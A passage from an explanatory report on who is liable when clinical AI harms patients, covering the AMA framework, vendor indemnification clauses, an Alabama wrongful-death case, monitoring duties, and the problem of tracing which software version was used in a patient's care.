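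*Clinical AI's Liability Question Is Really an Access Question* (Balonis, 2026) gives the fullest account of hospitals' responsibilities. It describes a framework that holds healthcare organizations accountable for how they select, install, govern and monitor AI. Under it, physicians are responsible for the clinical judgment they can meaningfully exercise, and their oversight can't make up for weak evidence or poor design. The framework is a policy position with no legal force.

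In the penicillin example, the doctor who signed the note had been in the room and could have noticed the omission. But the hospital had told its doctors that the product was reliable, based on tests of a version no longer in use. The hospital was responsible for monitoring, but only the vendor knew about the change, so the hospital had no reason to run a new test that week. If the vendor had given 60 days' notice and the hospital had skipped its regression test, the hospital would have had much less of an excuse.

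Contracts can shift the cost regardless of what each party knew. *AMA lays out who should be liable when clinical AI harms patients* (Bruce, 2026) reports that the framework also targets vendors' indemnification clauses, which settle who pays if a patient sues. In an Alabama wrongful death case over a screening tool for heart abnormalities, the software's developer avoided liability because its license left final medical decisions to doctors (Bettelheim, 2026, *Doctors want liability shield from AI mistakes*). The case didn't involve an update, but a vendor with a similar clause could use the same defense after a silent update.

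Two weeks after the framework, the AMA went further and called for state and federal laws to protect physicians who use an AI product as intended. If a hospital, insurer or vendor requires physicians to use a particular product, the AMA wants that organization to be responsible for harmful errors. It also wants AI companies to carry enough liability insurance and to disclose their products' limitations and performance data. The AMA represents the physicians this policy would protect, and excusing them too readily could weaken their incentive to read the notes they sign. The argument is stronger for required products, because a physician who distrusts an updated product may not be allowed to stop using it.

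Hospitals generally want developers and vendors to monitor performance, since flaws are hard to see from outside. AdvaMed, the device makers' trade group, wants the FDA to avoid monitoring requirements that add work regardless of a product's risk. Martin Hilbert of the University of California, Davis, told Bettelheim that courts around the country are finding companies responsible for what their AI systems do, a trend that would favor physicians and hospitals more than the Alabama result did.

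Monitoring can't be left entirely to the vendor or the hospital, because the vendor knows when the software changed and can compare versions, while the hospital has the patients, the local threshold and the eventual diagnoses. The health lawyer Alaap Shah argues in PYMNTS's *Hospitals Can’t Outsource AI Accountability* (2026) that hospitals can't transfer their responsibility to vendors. A contract can make the vendor pay for a mistake, but the hospital still has its own duty to its patients.

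In *‘AI is a living organism’* (October 2026), Dyrda interviewed Nirav Shah of Endeavor Health and Danny Lee of Johns Hopkins Medicine Community Physicians about vendors' accountability after a product goes into use. Both are chief medical information officers, the doctors who oversee a health system's clinical software.

All of these arrangements depend on being able to show which version was used in a patient's care. Balonis says an AI product often reads patient records through a shared account, so the hospital's log shows the account, the application's log shows a request, and the vendor keeps its own data. In a 2026 survey of 459 security, compliance and technology staff by Balonis's employer, Kiteworks, which sells data-security software, half said they couldn't produce a complete record of AI data access within one business day. The survey asked about access to data rather than model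 versions, but a version number is just as easy to lose, and if only the vendor has it, a hospital investigating the penicillin error would have to ask the company it might sue.
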